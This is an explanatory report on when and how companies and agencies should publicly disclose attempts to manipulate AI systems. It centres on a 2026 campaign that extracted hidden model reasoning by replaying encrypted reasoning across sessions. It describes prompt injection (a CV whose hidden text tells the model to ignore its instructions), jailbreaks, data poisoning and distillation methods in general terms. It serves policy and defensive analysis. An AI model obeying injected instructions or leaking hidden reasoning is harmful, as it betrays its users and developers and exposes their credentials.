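# Delayed public disclosure of attempts to manipulate AI systems: the case for it and the operational-security objections

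## What counts as a manipulation attempt, and what there is to disclose

Companies that run AI models regularly catch people trying to trick the models, poison them or extract secrets from them, and government agencies catch such people too. Each time, someone has to decide whether to tell the public, when, and in how much detail. One option is delayed public disclosure, in which the company or agency publishes an account of the attempt only after a limited period for containing the attack, warning others and fixing the weakness. Until then, those who know about the attempt observe an embargo, an agreement not to publish.

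Delayed public disclosure comes from software security, where "coordinated disclosure" means telling the maker of a faulty program first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. Some people would instead put operational security first and withhold whatever helps an adversary get past a defence, thwart an investigation or expose a source, for as long as it helps. Others would share the information only inside a trusted circle, a closed group of companies or agencies that exchange attack reports under agreed limits. Supporters of these three approaches often fail to address each other's arguments because they have different events in mind, or different pieces of information about the same event.

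### The main kinds of attempt

A manipulation attempt is a deliberate effort to make an AI system act against the intentions of its developer or its user, whether or not the effort succeeds. Five kinds are relevant to this report.

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help someone make a weapon, but comply when the person recasts the request as a scene in a novel.

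The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, and these instructions divert the model from the user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has put invisible text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Instructions can also be hidden in an image attached to an email, as the UK government's *AI insights prompt risks* points out.

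Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the data from which a model learns so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a manufacturer might fill forums with fake reviews in the hope that the next generation of chatbots will recommend its product. According to *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from the Japanese government's AI safety institute (AISI Japan), planted data can also make a model leak other parts of its training data, or defeat a later effort to make it forget particular samples.

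Adversarial distillation is closer to copying. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines it as adversarial when the use of the other model's outputs or reasoning is "systematic and unauthorized". Without ever accessing the original model's files, a rival firm might open thousands of accounts under false names, ask millions of questions and train its own model on the answers.

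The last kind is insider tampering, which doesn't require tricking the model. A chatbot runs under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its users normally do not see. An employee with the right access could add a line telling it to speak well of one political candidate, without telling colleagues. Such tampering is awkward for the company to disclose, because it would have to publish an account of its own staff and controls.

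Organisations don't all use these labels in the same way. AISI Japan sorts attacks into twelve types by the part of the system they target (training, the model itself, its input, its output). It lists the bypassing of safeguards among the effects of prompt injection, so its category includes much of what others call jailbreaking. The US standards agency NIST (2025) published its own taxonomy, with a glossary. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists harmonised terminology among the field's needs. As a result, two organisations' totals for "prompt injections" may not measure the same thing.

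### Where the edges are

A model that answers a million ordinary questions from one customer is doing what its developer built it to do, so heavy use alone is not manipulation. In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies accepted that distillation itself is a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They objected to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts, proxies that disguised where requests came from, and efforts to get around the providers' controls.

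A prompt designed to make a model reveal what its developer has told it to withhold, such as the system prompt or the model's private record of its reasoning, counts as a manipulation attempt even if one person sends it once. A court may not recognise it as theft, however. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, doubts that distillation amounts to theft of trade secrets, because anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs. It has the same doubt about jailbreaks that extract hidden system prompts, but says the case would change if distillers could obtain things like full non-public reasoning chains.

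Real campaigns mix the two sorts of behaviour. ASIS International reported that a White House memo of April 2026 accused Chinese actors of combining tens of thousands of proxy accounts with jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of them asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which supplied a training signal for another model. A schoolteacher might send a very similar request. Anthropic says it recognised the operation from synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It makes sense to treat such a campaign as a single attempt, as the companies do, but the headline figure then counts exchanges, an unknown share of which would look innocent on their own.

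Some related events fall outside the subject. Stealing a model's files through a security flaw in a network device is a conventional break-in, and AISI Japan leaves it out of its catalogue for that reason. Using a model to attack somebody else's computers is misuse of AI, and counts as manipulation only if the attacker first has to get past the model's safeguards. Researchers who probe a model can look exactly like attackers in the logs, but they intend to tell the company what they find.

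### Flaw, attempt, incident

*Position*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, borrows four terms from cybersecurity. A weakness is a type of bug or fault that someone can exploit. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that a threat could exploit or trigger. An attack is the realisation of a specific threat. An incident is any event that endangers, or could have endangered, a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For most purposes, three terms are enough: flaw (covering both weakness and vulnerability), attempt, and incident that caused harm.

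The recruiter's case shows the difference between a flaw, an attempt, and harm. The flaw is that the model doesn't reliably distinguish text it should obey from text it should only read. The attempt is the candidate's hidden sentence. Harm follows only if the recruiter interviews that candidate instead of a better one. A flaw can exist for years without anyone trying to exploit it, many attempts fail, and a model can cause harm without an attacker.

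Security and AI policy tend to use the word "incident" differently. Under the security definition, a foiled attempt may well count because it potentially jeopardised the system, whereas in AI policy the word usually centres on harm. Bieringer and colleagues examined an OECD reporting format that draft standards for AI incident reports are building on. It has 29 fields, including who suffered harm and what the impact was, but none covers the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. They make a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act. Under a purely harm-based rule, a company that stops a large campaign in time may have nothing to report, even though other companies would want to know about it. Public databases do not fill this gap. Of the nine that Bieringer and colleagues reviewed, five draw on already public material, such as research papers and press reports, so an attempt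 that nobody publishes is unlikely to appear in them.

The distinction between flaws and attempts also affects what secrecy protects. Software disclosure customs developed around flaws. A flaw in a program normally has an owner and a fix, and once users have installed the fix, there is little left to hide. But whoever is behind a manipulation attempt may still be active and can read public disclosures, so defenders also want to hide how much they know.

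### What happens after detection

The company usually contains the attempt first, by banning accounts, blocking a pattern of requests, switching off a feature or restoring the original system prompt. The attacker can see these measures, and so may well learn of the detection before the company's customers do. The September 2026 advisory, as eSecurity Planet describes it, documented attackers who switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and who tested whether the provider had quietly altered the model's behaviour to frustrate them. Keeping the attempt secret after that still hides how the company noticed it, and keeps the technique from people who have not yet thought of it.

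While containing the activity, staff also try to establish when it began, what the attackers obtained, which other accounts belong to them and who they are. Investigation can conflict with containment, because leaving an account open for another week may lead staff to ten more but also allows another week of losses.

Companies also send private warnings to customers whose data or tools the attack touched, and to other developers, since, as Bieringer and colleagues observe, attacks on AI generally do not depend on one particular model. Warning others before a company is certain what happened can also help its investigation. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated its attributions.

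The company may then report the attempt to a regulator, the police or an intelligence agency, sometimes because a law requires it and sometimes because the company wants help. Publication usually comes last, if it happens at all, but the order can vary. A journalist or an outside researcher can force publication before the investigation has finished, and a government may hear of an attack before the company does.

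### The layers of a disclosure

An account of an attempt contains pieces of information that can be disclosed separately and carry different risks. The table lists them roughly from least to most sensitive, using the invented example of a hiring platform that has caught applicants planting hidden text. "Indicators of compromise" are technical traces, such as network addresses or account patterns, that let others look for the same attacker.

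| Layer | What the hiring platform would say | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| That an attempt happened | Someone tried to divert our screening model in March | That we noticed |
| Counts | 300 CVs from 40 accounts | How much we missed, if the attacker sent 500 |
| Target | The model that ranks applicants | Where others might try |
| General technique | Hidden text in uploaded files | The idea, to people who had not had it |
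| Indicators of compromise | Account names, network addresses, traces in the files | Which of their tools the attackers must replace |
| Attribution | A particular CV-writing service | That we have a suspect, and whom |
| Exact prompts | The wording of the hidden text | A working attack, ready to copy |
| How we detected it | The check that flagged the files | What to test against until a file passes |

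The ranking is debatable in places. Naming a small criminal group may do no harm, while naming a company in a rival state has legal and diplomatic consequences, and a mistake there is hard to take back. Exact prompts become less dangerous once a working fix, if one exists, is in place. A detection method is worth protecting for as long as the defender relies on it.

Each layer can also be disclosed in more or less detail. Anthropic published the kinds of evidence behind its attributions, including correlated IP addresses and request metadata. This gives readers some reason to believe the attributions, but it also reveals something about detection, the most sensitive layer in the table. For example, the next operator could learn not to pay for every account with the same card. Even so, a list of evidence types is much less useful to an attacker than the thresholds that trigger an alarm.

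The company therefore decides what to disclose for each layer and each audience, rather than making a single choice to publish or withhold. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that, in its 2026 extraction case, OpenAI published counts and the general method, named a suspect, declined to say more "for security reasons", and passed information to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

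The meaning of a call for more "sharing" depends on who would receive the information. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than twenty experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security. The experts wanted systems that would connect AI labs, industry and government. That list doesn't include the public, so the ranking is good evidence that they wanted sharing within trusted groups, but little evidence about whether they wanted publication.

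### Labelling the audience: the Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams commonly mark who may see a piece of information with a colour. The standard is FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from an international association of incident-response teams. Version 2.0 has four labels, one of them with a stricter variant:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. In a meeting, that means the people present.
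- TLP:AMBER lets recipients pass the information on within their organisation and to its clients, to those who need to know. TLP:AMBER+STRICT stops at the organisation.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider community, such as everyone who works in cybersecurity, but not through publicly accessible channels.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

The source chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must get the source's explicit permission. FIRST allows "organisation" to cover all the members of an information-sharing body, so an AMBER note to an industry forum may reach every company in it.

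The hiring platform could use all four labels for the same attempt. It might name its suspect to two investigators on a call under RED, send the exact hidden text to its model supplier under AMBER, share the network addresses with other recruiters' security teams under GREEN, and publish the numbers and the fact that the attempt happened under CLEAR.

The protocol relies on agreement among people who expect to deal with each other again. FIRST says the protocol is not a formal classification scheme and its labels are not intended to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public body could not cite a RED label as legal grounds for refusing a request. The standard also sets no date on which a label expires. Information marked RED stays RED until the source agrees to release it, and any embargo with an end date has to be set separately.

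## One campaign from detection to publication: OpenAI, July to September 2026

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped a coordinated attempt to extract its models' private reasoning. It had shut down the operation two months earlier, and in the meantime outside researchers had published the weakness that made it possible. The case therefore shows fairly clearly what a delay can keep secret.

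Modern models write out their reasoning at length before answering. AI companies usually show users only a summary, partly because a competitor could train its own model on the full text. But when a developer's software connects to the model directly, the company often sends the reasoning in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next message so that the model can continue from it. Johnson says that in the July campaign, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where they had a model write it out in plain text. OpenAI says they did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored user conversations.

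### A warning in May

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) had described the underlying flaw on 29 May in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. After a weekend of experiments, he found that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted encrypted reasoning from a different conversation, or even from a different customer's account. In one test, a number that a model had reasoned about in one session turned up unprompted in a new session on another account. Mostly, though, he could not get the models to reveal anything he had told them to keep secret. He told readers to keep their expectations low and said he was posting partly so that someone else could try.

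Green had first reported his results through both companies' bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and he sent his scripts, "but too late". Anthropic saw no security implications, though it said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green took these answers as permission to publish. He does not mention telling Google. He still urged the companies to stop encrypted reasoning from working across sessions and accounts, although he couldn't say exactly what harm would follow if they didn't.

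OpenAI had a report of the flaw more than a month before the earliest activity it later traced. Setting the report aside may have been defensible given the evidence Green had. Nobody has shown that the operators read his post, and a company willing to run thousands of accounts to get the reasoning would have had reason to study the encrypted blocks even without it.

### Four weeks in July

The campaign's earliest known activity was on 1 July, according to Johnson, and the campaign grew gradually over about three weeks. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that fitted the same extraction pattern, from about 4,000 users. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation that day.

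The 16,000 figure counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded, as a Japanese news report points out (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026)). Press accounts give no figure for how many worked or how much reasoning the operators extracted. The requests come to only about four per user over two days, and at that rate no account would have stood out by volume. OpenAI presumably caught the campaign through similarities among the requests or links between the accounts. Knowing which method it used would help anyone planning another campaign.

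It isn't clear when OpenAI noticed the campaign. Johnson writes that the company first spotted the activity on 1 July. OpenAI says only that the "earliest observed activity" occurred in the first week of July, which could equally describe activity its staff found in old logs after the surge. OpenAI took 27 days to stop the campaign if it knew on 1 July, but only four if the surge on 24 July alerted it.

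### The same weakness at three providers

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues published *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* on 10 August 2026, 13 days after OpenAI had stopped the campaign. They were friendly researchers building on Green's post, and their tests in early July had recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Their tests overlapped with the start of the campaign and may have looked much like the campaign in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI told Johnson's readers that it was unclear whether all the activity it had seen was related. Some of the low-level activity in early July could have been research.

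Panfilov and colleagues also showed that the flaw endangered people who had no part in the competition between AI companies. Developers often post logs of their sessions with AI agents so that others can check or continue the work, and these logs can include encrypted reasoning that the developers cannot read. The researchers collected 6,708 such logs from public sites and recovered 315,320 pieces of reasoning. About one log in twenty exposed at least one real sensitive item. Excluding test data, the items included 62 API keys (credentials that let one program use another), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

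Deleting secrets from the visible part of a log didn't always protect them. Of the 704 items recovered from real user sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Sometimes a user asked the agent to remove private details before publication, and the agent leaked them by listing them in its hidden reasoning. In a companion article for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone who shared such logs to treat the information in them as breached.

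The researchers told all three AI companies, as well as Microsoft and the model-hosting site Hugging Face, before publishing. The three AI companies acknowledged the report, after which the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. Neither the paper nor the article gives the dates when each company was told or fixed the flaw, but Johnson reports that outside researchers told OpenAI of a similar vulnerability in August. If those researchers were Panfilov's group, which seems likely, OpenAI had less than two weeks' notice before the paper came out, and it had already stopped the July campaign.

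Johnson lists a fix for the bug that let users carry encrypted reasoning between conversations, but doesn't date it. OpenAI may have made the fix in July, when it banned the accounts, or only after the researchers' report. If it was after the report, the "fully disrupted" operation would have lost its accounts while the method still worked for anyone else who knew it.

### What OpenAI published on 30 September

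| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI's post |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Green publishes the flaw | 124 |
| 1 July | Earliest campaign activity | 91 |
| 24 July | Two-day surge begins | 68 |
| 28 July | OpenAI stops the campaign | 64 |
| 10 August | Researchers publish a working attack on three providers | 51 |
| 8 September | US agencies publish an advisory on distillation | 22 |
| 30 September | OpenAI publishes | 0 |

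OpenAI published its post 91 days after the first activity and 64 days after the disruption. The 64-day figure is the better measure of the delay, since few people would expect a company to announce an operation it was still trying to stop.

The company gave the dates, the counts and the general method, and said it had banned accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls and expanded its network monitoring. It called the method "novel", which is fair if it means that in July nobody had publicly shown the method working at scale. By 30 September, however, Green's post was four months old, and the researchers had published far more technical detail than OpenAI gave. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) had also shared their findings on his blog on 8 September, in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*.

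OpenAI also said that individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning for this in the post. When CyberScoop, the security news site he writes for, asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". The refusal may be fair, since such evidence can expose detection methods, but Anthropic had at least listed the kinds of evidence behind its own attributions.

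Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported the attribution the same day, against the background of tension between Washington and Beijing. Readers had reason to want evidence, because in July, the day before the surge began, Shen (2026) had reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers were criticising American distillation claims against Moonshot as unsupported. In their September advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named Moonshot and listed reasoning extraction among the tactics in use. The advisory makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, but it is only partly independent support if the agencies relied on information from AI companies.

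Other developers got a private warning. OpenAI told Johnson's outlet that the same vulnerability existed in other companies' models, and that it had shared information about the incident with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been exchanging reports of distillation through the Forum since at least April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The date of the warning is not public. A warning in July would have reached Anthropic and Google before the researchers' paper did, while one in late September would have added little to the paper.

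OpenAI's statement about other models also seems to conflict with the researchers' report in August that their attacks no longer worked at any of the three providers. OpenAI may have meant smaller companies' models, or variants of the attack that the first repairs had missed.

### The November fix

Variants were evidently still a problem at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, described a broader set of defences and an internal test of them. In that test, AI attackers tried to extract hidden reasoning and changed their approach according to the responses they got. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates:

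| What the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards at launch in September | GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The newer system ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone alters an earlier message. It also stops older, less protected models from reading a newer model's reasoning. Classifiers check for leaks in the model's answers and in the data it sends to outside tools.

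These figures come from OpenAI's own test, and the two columns differ in both the model and its safeguards, so they don't isolate the effect of any one change. The 54.0% figure suggests that OpenAI's newest model was still quite easy to exploit in September, around the time the company described the general method to the public. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the model's launch and the post, but if so, it has not said by how much. The figure is also not an estimate of how often the July operators succeeded.

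Under the new defences, an honest customer whose software shortens or edits old messages can lose the reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more and sometimes gives worse results. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to the secrecy itself, arguing that users pay for the reasoning and that it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

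OpenAI justified the effort with an experiment. It trained two copies of a model on the work of a stronger one, giving one copy the full reasoning and the other only summaries, then tested both on finding and exploiting software flaws. When both were allowed the most thinking, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on one test and 38.4% on a second, against 26.2% and 30.6% for the other copy. When both were allowed only a little, it scored lower than the other copy on the first test, 13.6% against 18.0%. The experiment supports the claim that stolen reasoning can pass on dangerous skills, though the advantage depends on how much thinking the new model is allowed.

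In its November post, OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, after a sharp rise over the summer. In a busy week, that number could exceed the 15,000 users in the July campaign. OpenAI promised to describe another recent campaign soon, but it has disclosed most of this enforcement only as a total.

### What the 64 days could have bought, and what they could have cost

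The most familiar reason for an embargo is to allow time to repair the flaw, but repair time explains little of the delay here. The researchers could no longer reproduce their attack on OpenAI by 10 August, so fixing the specific bug probably took no more than 13 of the 64 days. The broader weakness needed more time to fix, but OpenAI published before releasing the model with the stronger defences.

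The need to keep the method secret explains even less of the delay, because after 10 August anyone could read how to do it. For the remaining 51 days, OpenAI withheld the fact that someone had already used the method, along with the dates, the scale and the suspect. The operators knew most of this, and they would have learned from mass bans in July that OpenAI had found them.

An investigation is a better explanation for the delay. Connecting 15,000 users to one another, and some of them to a particular company, could easily take weeks, and a false accusation against a Chinese competitor would have been hard to withdraw. OpenAI has not explained the timing, but it may also have wanted to finish its new monitoring before the operators learned what it had counted, or to let the government publish first. Even so, an unfinished attribution would have been a reason to withhold only Moonshot's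 name, so OpenAI could have announced the campaign in August and named a suspect in September.

Other AI developers could have benefited most from an announcement in August. Anthropic had looked at Green's report in May and seen no security implications, and OpenAI had been unable to reproduce it. A company assessing such a report has to guess whether anyone will exploit the flaw. OpenAI knew by late July that someone had done so on a large scale. If OpenAI promptly told the Frontier Model Forum, the largest developers lost nothing by the public delay, but companies outside such groups had to wait until 30 September to find out.

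People who had posted logs were most at risk before the researchers published, because anyone who understood the flaw in July could have decoded their passwords, and they had no reason to change them. Green had already told OpenAI that encrypted reasoning worked across accounts, so the company had the information it needed to recognize the danger. It is not public whether OpenAI did recognize it or privately warned any of those users. The researchers issued the general warning to users on 10 August, seven weeks before OpenAI's post.

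## The case for publishing after a delay

As in OpenAI's case, most of the people who could use the news of an attack often work outside the company that detected it. The case for telling everyone, though not immediately, has five premises:

1. Attackers use the same techniques against several companies.
2. Models from different companies share weaknesses, so those techniques often work.
3. The company that detects an attack can't privately warn everyone who needs to know.
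4. The public and lawmakers can't judge a risk they never hear about.
5. Publishing helps copycats, but a short wait for a fix removes most of that danger.

Security analysts use the term "collective defence" for the idea that one victim's experience should protect the rest. The arguments in this section would support immediate publication if there were no reason to wait, and publication would need another justification if private warnings already reached everyone who matters.

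### The same attackers at several companies

The most detailed evidence is an account Anthropic published on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges with it, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

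The three campaigns used similar methods. According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from proxy services, which run large networks of accounts and replace each account that gets banned. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with unrelated customers' traffic. These services resell other companies' models as well as Claude, so a network that Anthropic shuts out can keep operating on those models.

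There are also signs that one attacker moved between targets. Anthropic says that Moonshot, in a later phase of its campaign, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. OpenAI has since linked people working for Moonshot to the July campaign against its own models' reasoning. Both accusers compete with Moonshot, but if both are right, it pursued the same kind of material at two developers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Google documented a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, though Google didn't name the attacker.

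Attackers can also move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Developers that learn of such a campaign months later are far behind the attacker. But an attacker who follows product announcements that closely will presumably read security announcements as well.

### Weaknesses that models have in common

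The reasoning flaw that was exploitable at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the clearest example of a shared weakness. The evidence that jailbreaks exploit shared weaknesses is a little less direct. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, are most concerned about "universal" jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request but don't necessarily work on other models.

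One of the two authors took part in research that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models tested. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. The same techniques often work on different models, but the exact wording that defeats one model may fail on another. The general technique is therefore probably more useful to other defenders than the prompts are, and it is also safer to publish.

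Some of the weaknesses that companies share are outside the model, in areas such as sign-up processes. Anthropic reported that attackers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. That report could prompt any other company with a student discount to check its own sign-up process.

### Who a private warning misses

Anthropic said it was privately sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It said it also published to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", because no company could solve the problem alone.

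That group is large, and nobody has a list of its members. CNAS describes how requests reach a model. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the model's outputs with the companies that make the models. Other customers use routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to whichever model suits it. If an attacker spreads a campaign across these routes, each company sees only a fragment of it.

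Legal constraints and privacy commitments also limit what these companies can tell one another about live traffic, according to CNAS. A published report avoids some of this difficulty because it can give counts and describe the method without including any customer's data, but readers then can't use it to look for particular accounts.

Even the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own trusted circle, has seen a need for public information. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) gives an overview of common methods so that the wider AI industry can develop shared norms and safeguards. It describes techniques, but a developer deciding whether to spend money on a defence would also want to know whether anyone is using them.

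Private channels have had problems even among the large developers. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. They consulted experts in mid-2025, and sharing may have improved since, at least on distillation. Restrictive bug-bounty contracts can also stop an outside researcher from warning a second company.

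Sharing privately with more organizations, as defenders of private sharing might propose, would help routing services and smaller developers, but not people whom the company doesn't know are exposed. OpenAI had no obvious way to contact everyone who had posted an agent's logs on a public website.

Publication helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic said publicly in February that attackers wanted Claude's hidden reasoning, but in May it saw no security implications in Green's report.

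### What outsiders can do with the figures

Before February 2026, the public debate about distillation relied largely on assertions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, credits the February disclosures with documenting the practice "at an industrial scale". These disclosures included a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee, which OpenAI made public on 12 February, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

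Published figures let outsiders check claims, including those made by people who want tough action. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS says that even divided among the three companies, the total would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude".

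An equal share for each company would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, roughly 8 to 21 times the R1 dataset. That is a large difference, but only about one order of magnitude. The shares were also very unequal. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, and if its exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. Readers can calculate this only because Anthropic published a figure for each company.

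It's harder to show that lawmakers needed the attacks to be made public. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill to punish and deter such extraction, and the next day the White House issued its memo on distillation. Published figures may have contributed to both, but officials can learn about attacks in private. That month OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff separate classified briefings, which touched on the memo, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

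A classified briefing can inform politicians, but it excludes independent experts who might disagree with the company giving the briefing. In Senate testimony in April, AI policy researcher Toner (2026) accepted that distillation helps Chinese developers but argued that several other factors matter at least as much, and that Chinese engineers are genuinely innovative. Lawmakers who hear only from companies whose models have been distilled could easily miss these points.

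Companies have their own reasons to publish. Anthropic supports American controls on chip exports, and in its February account it argued that people who don't know about these attacks wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. The market research firm Forrester, in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, calls such disclosures marketing because they show customers that the company detected and stopped an attack. Forrester still considers them valuable because only the AI companies can see this activity. I expect voluntary disclosures to over-represent attacks that ended well for the company.

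### The case for publishing at once

All of this could justify publishing on the day of detection. The attackers already know what they did, so an embargo mainly keeps the information from their victims and from other developers. People who hear about an attack early can change a password or stop using a product. Publicity also pressures companies that would otherwise be slow to fix the problem.

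Researchers who find jailbreaks have some reason to doubt that companies act quickly on reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead of accepting contracts that would silence them indefinitely.

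They nevertheless reject immediate publication of powerful jailbreaks, because malicious readers could use them to collect dangerous information before the developer fixes the flaw. A later fix can't take that information back. There may be only a few original attackers, but a public recipe would enable many people who had neither the skill nor the idea to attempt the attack themselves. How often this happens is an empirical question, and software security has a longer record of evidence on it.

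The argument from public pressure is also weaker for attacks the developer detects itself. OpenAI learned about the July campaign without a public scandal and had a commercial reason to stop it. Public pressure would matter more for other developers with the same weakness, who might ignore a private warning.

A company can try to get the benefits of both approaches by warning people immediately and publishing the method later. This works best when the warning reveals little that attackers can use. Telling people in July to change any passwords in their posted logs would have protected some of them, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

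The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sets different rules for different kinds of flaws. For serious security flaws with a feasible fix, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. For problems in a model's behaviour, such as flattering its users, it may give no advance notice, particularly if no fix is near or if publicity would help people choose a safer product. It may also give no notice to companies that retaliate against researchers, and it withholds details that would mostly help malicious actors.

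### How much danger a wait removes

Whether a short delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly companies can fix vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say a company that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Some attacks may not be fixable at all.

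The distillation cases suggest that a first repair is quick and a second takes much longer. OpenAI closed the July route within about two weeks, but its stronger defences took until November. On 12 October, 231 days after Anthropic's first account, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

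Existing embargoes are shorter than that. Transluce's is 60 days, and Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* reports that in January 2027 Anthropic will reduce its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. Those periods suit flaws that someone can patch, but there is no reason to think they suit a campaign by an adversary who keeps adapting.

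### An illustrative model of the delay

The following model is this reference's own, with invented numbers. It shows how the length of the best delay depends on the speed of fixing and the cost of silence. Suppose a company publishes an attack technique T days after detecting it. The total loss is

L(T) = C·e^(−T/τ) + sT

C is the harm copycats would do if the company published before fixing anything. The time τ (tau) is the number of days the fix takes to reduce this potential harm to about 37% of C. The daily harm from silence is s, which includes harm to people who could have protected themselves and to other developers who could have prepared.

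Each extra day of waiting adds s to the loss and removes less copycat harm than the day before. The best time to publish is when the harm removed by waiting another day has fallen to s, which gives a delay of τ·ln(C/(sτ)). If C is 100, τ is 20 days and s is 1, the best delay is about 32 days.

| Day of publication | Copycat harm | Cost of silence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
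| 14 | 50 | 14 | 64 |
| 32 | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| 60 | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| 90 | 1 | 90 | 91 |

Publishing on any day between day 20 and day 45 leads to a loss at most five units greater than publishing on the best day. Waiting 90 days is almost as bad as not waiting at all, even though the fix is nearly complete by then.

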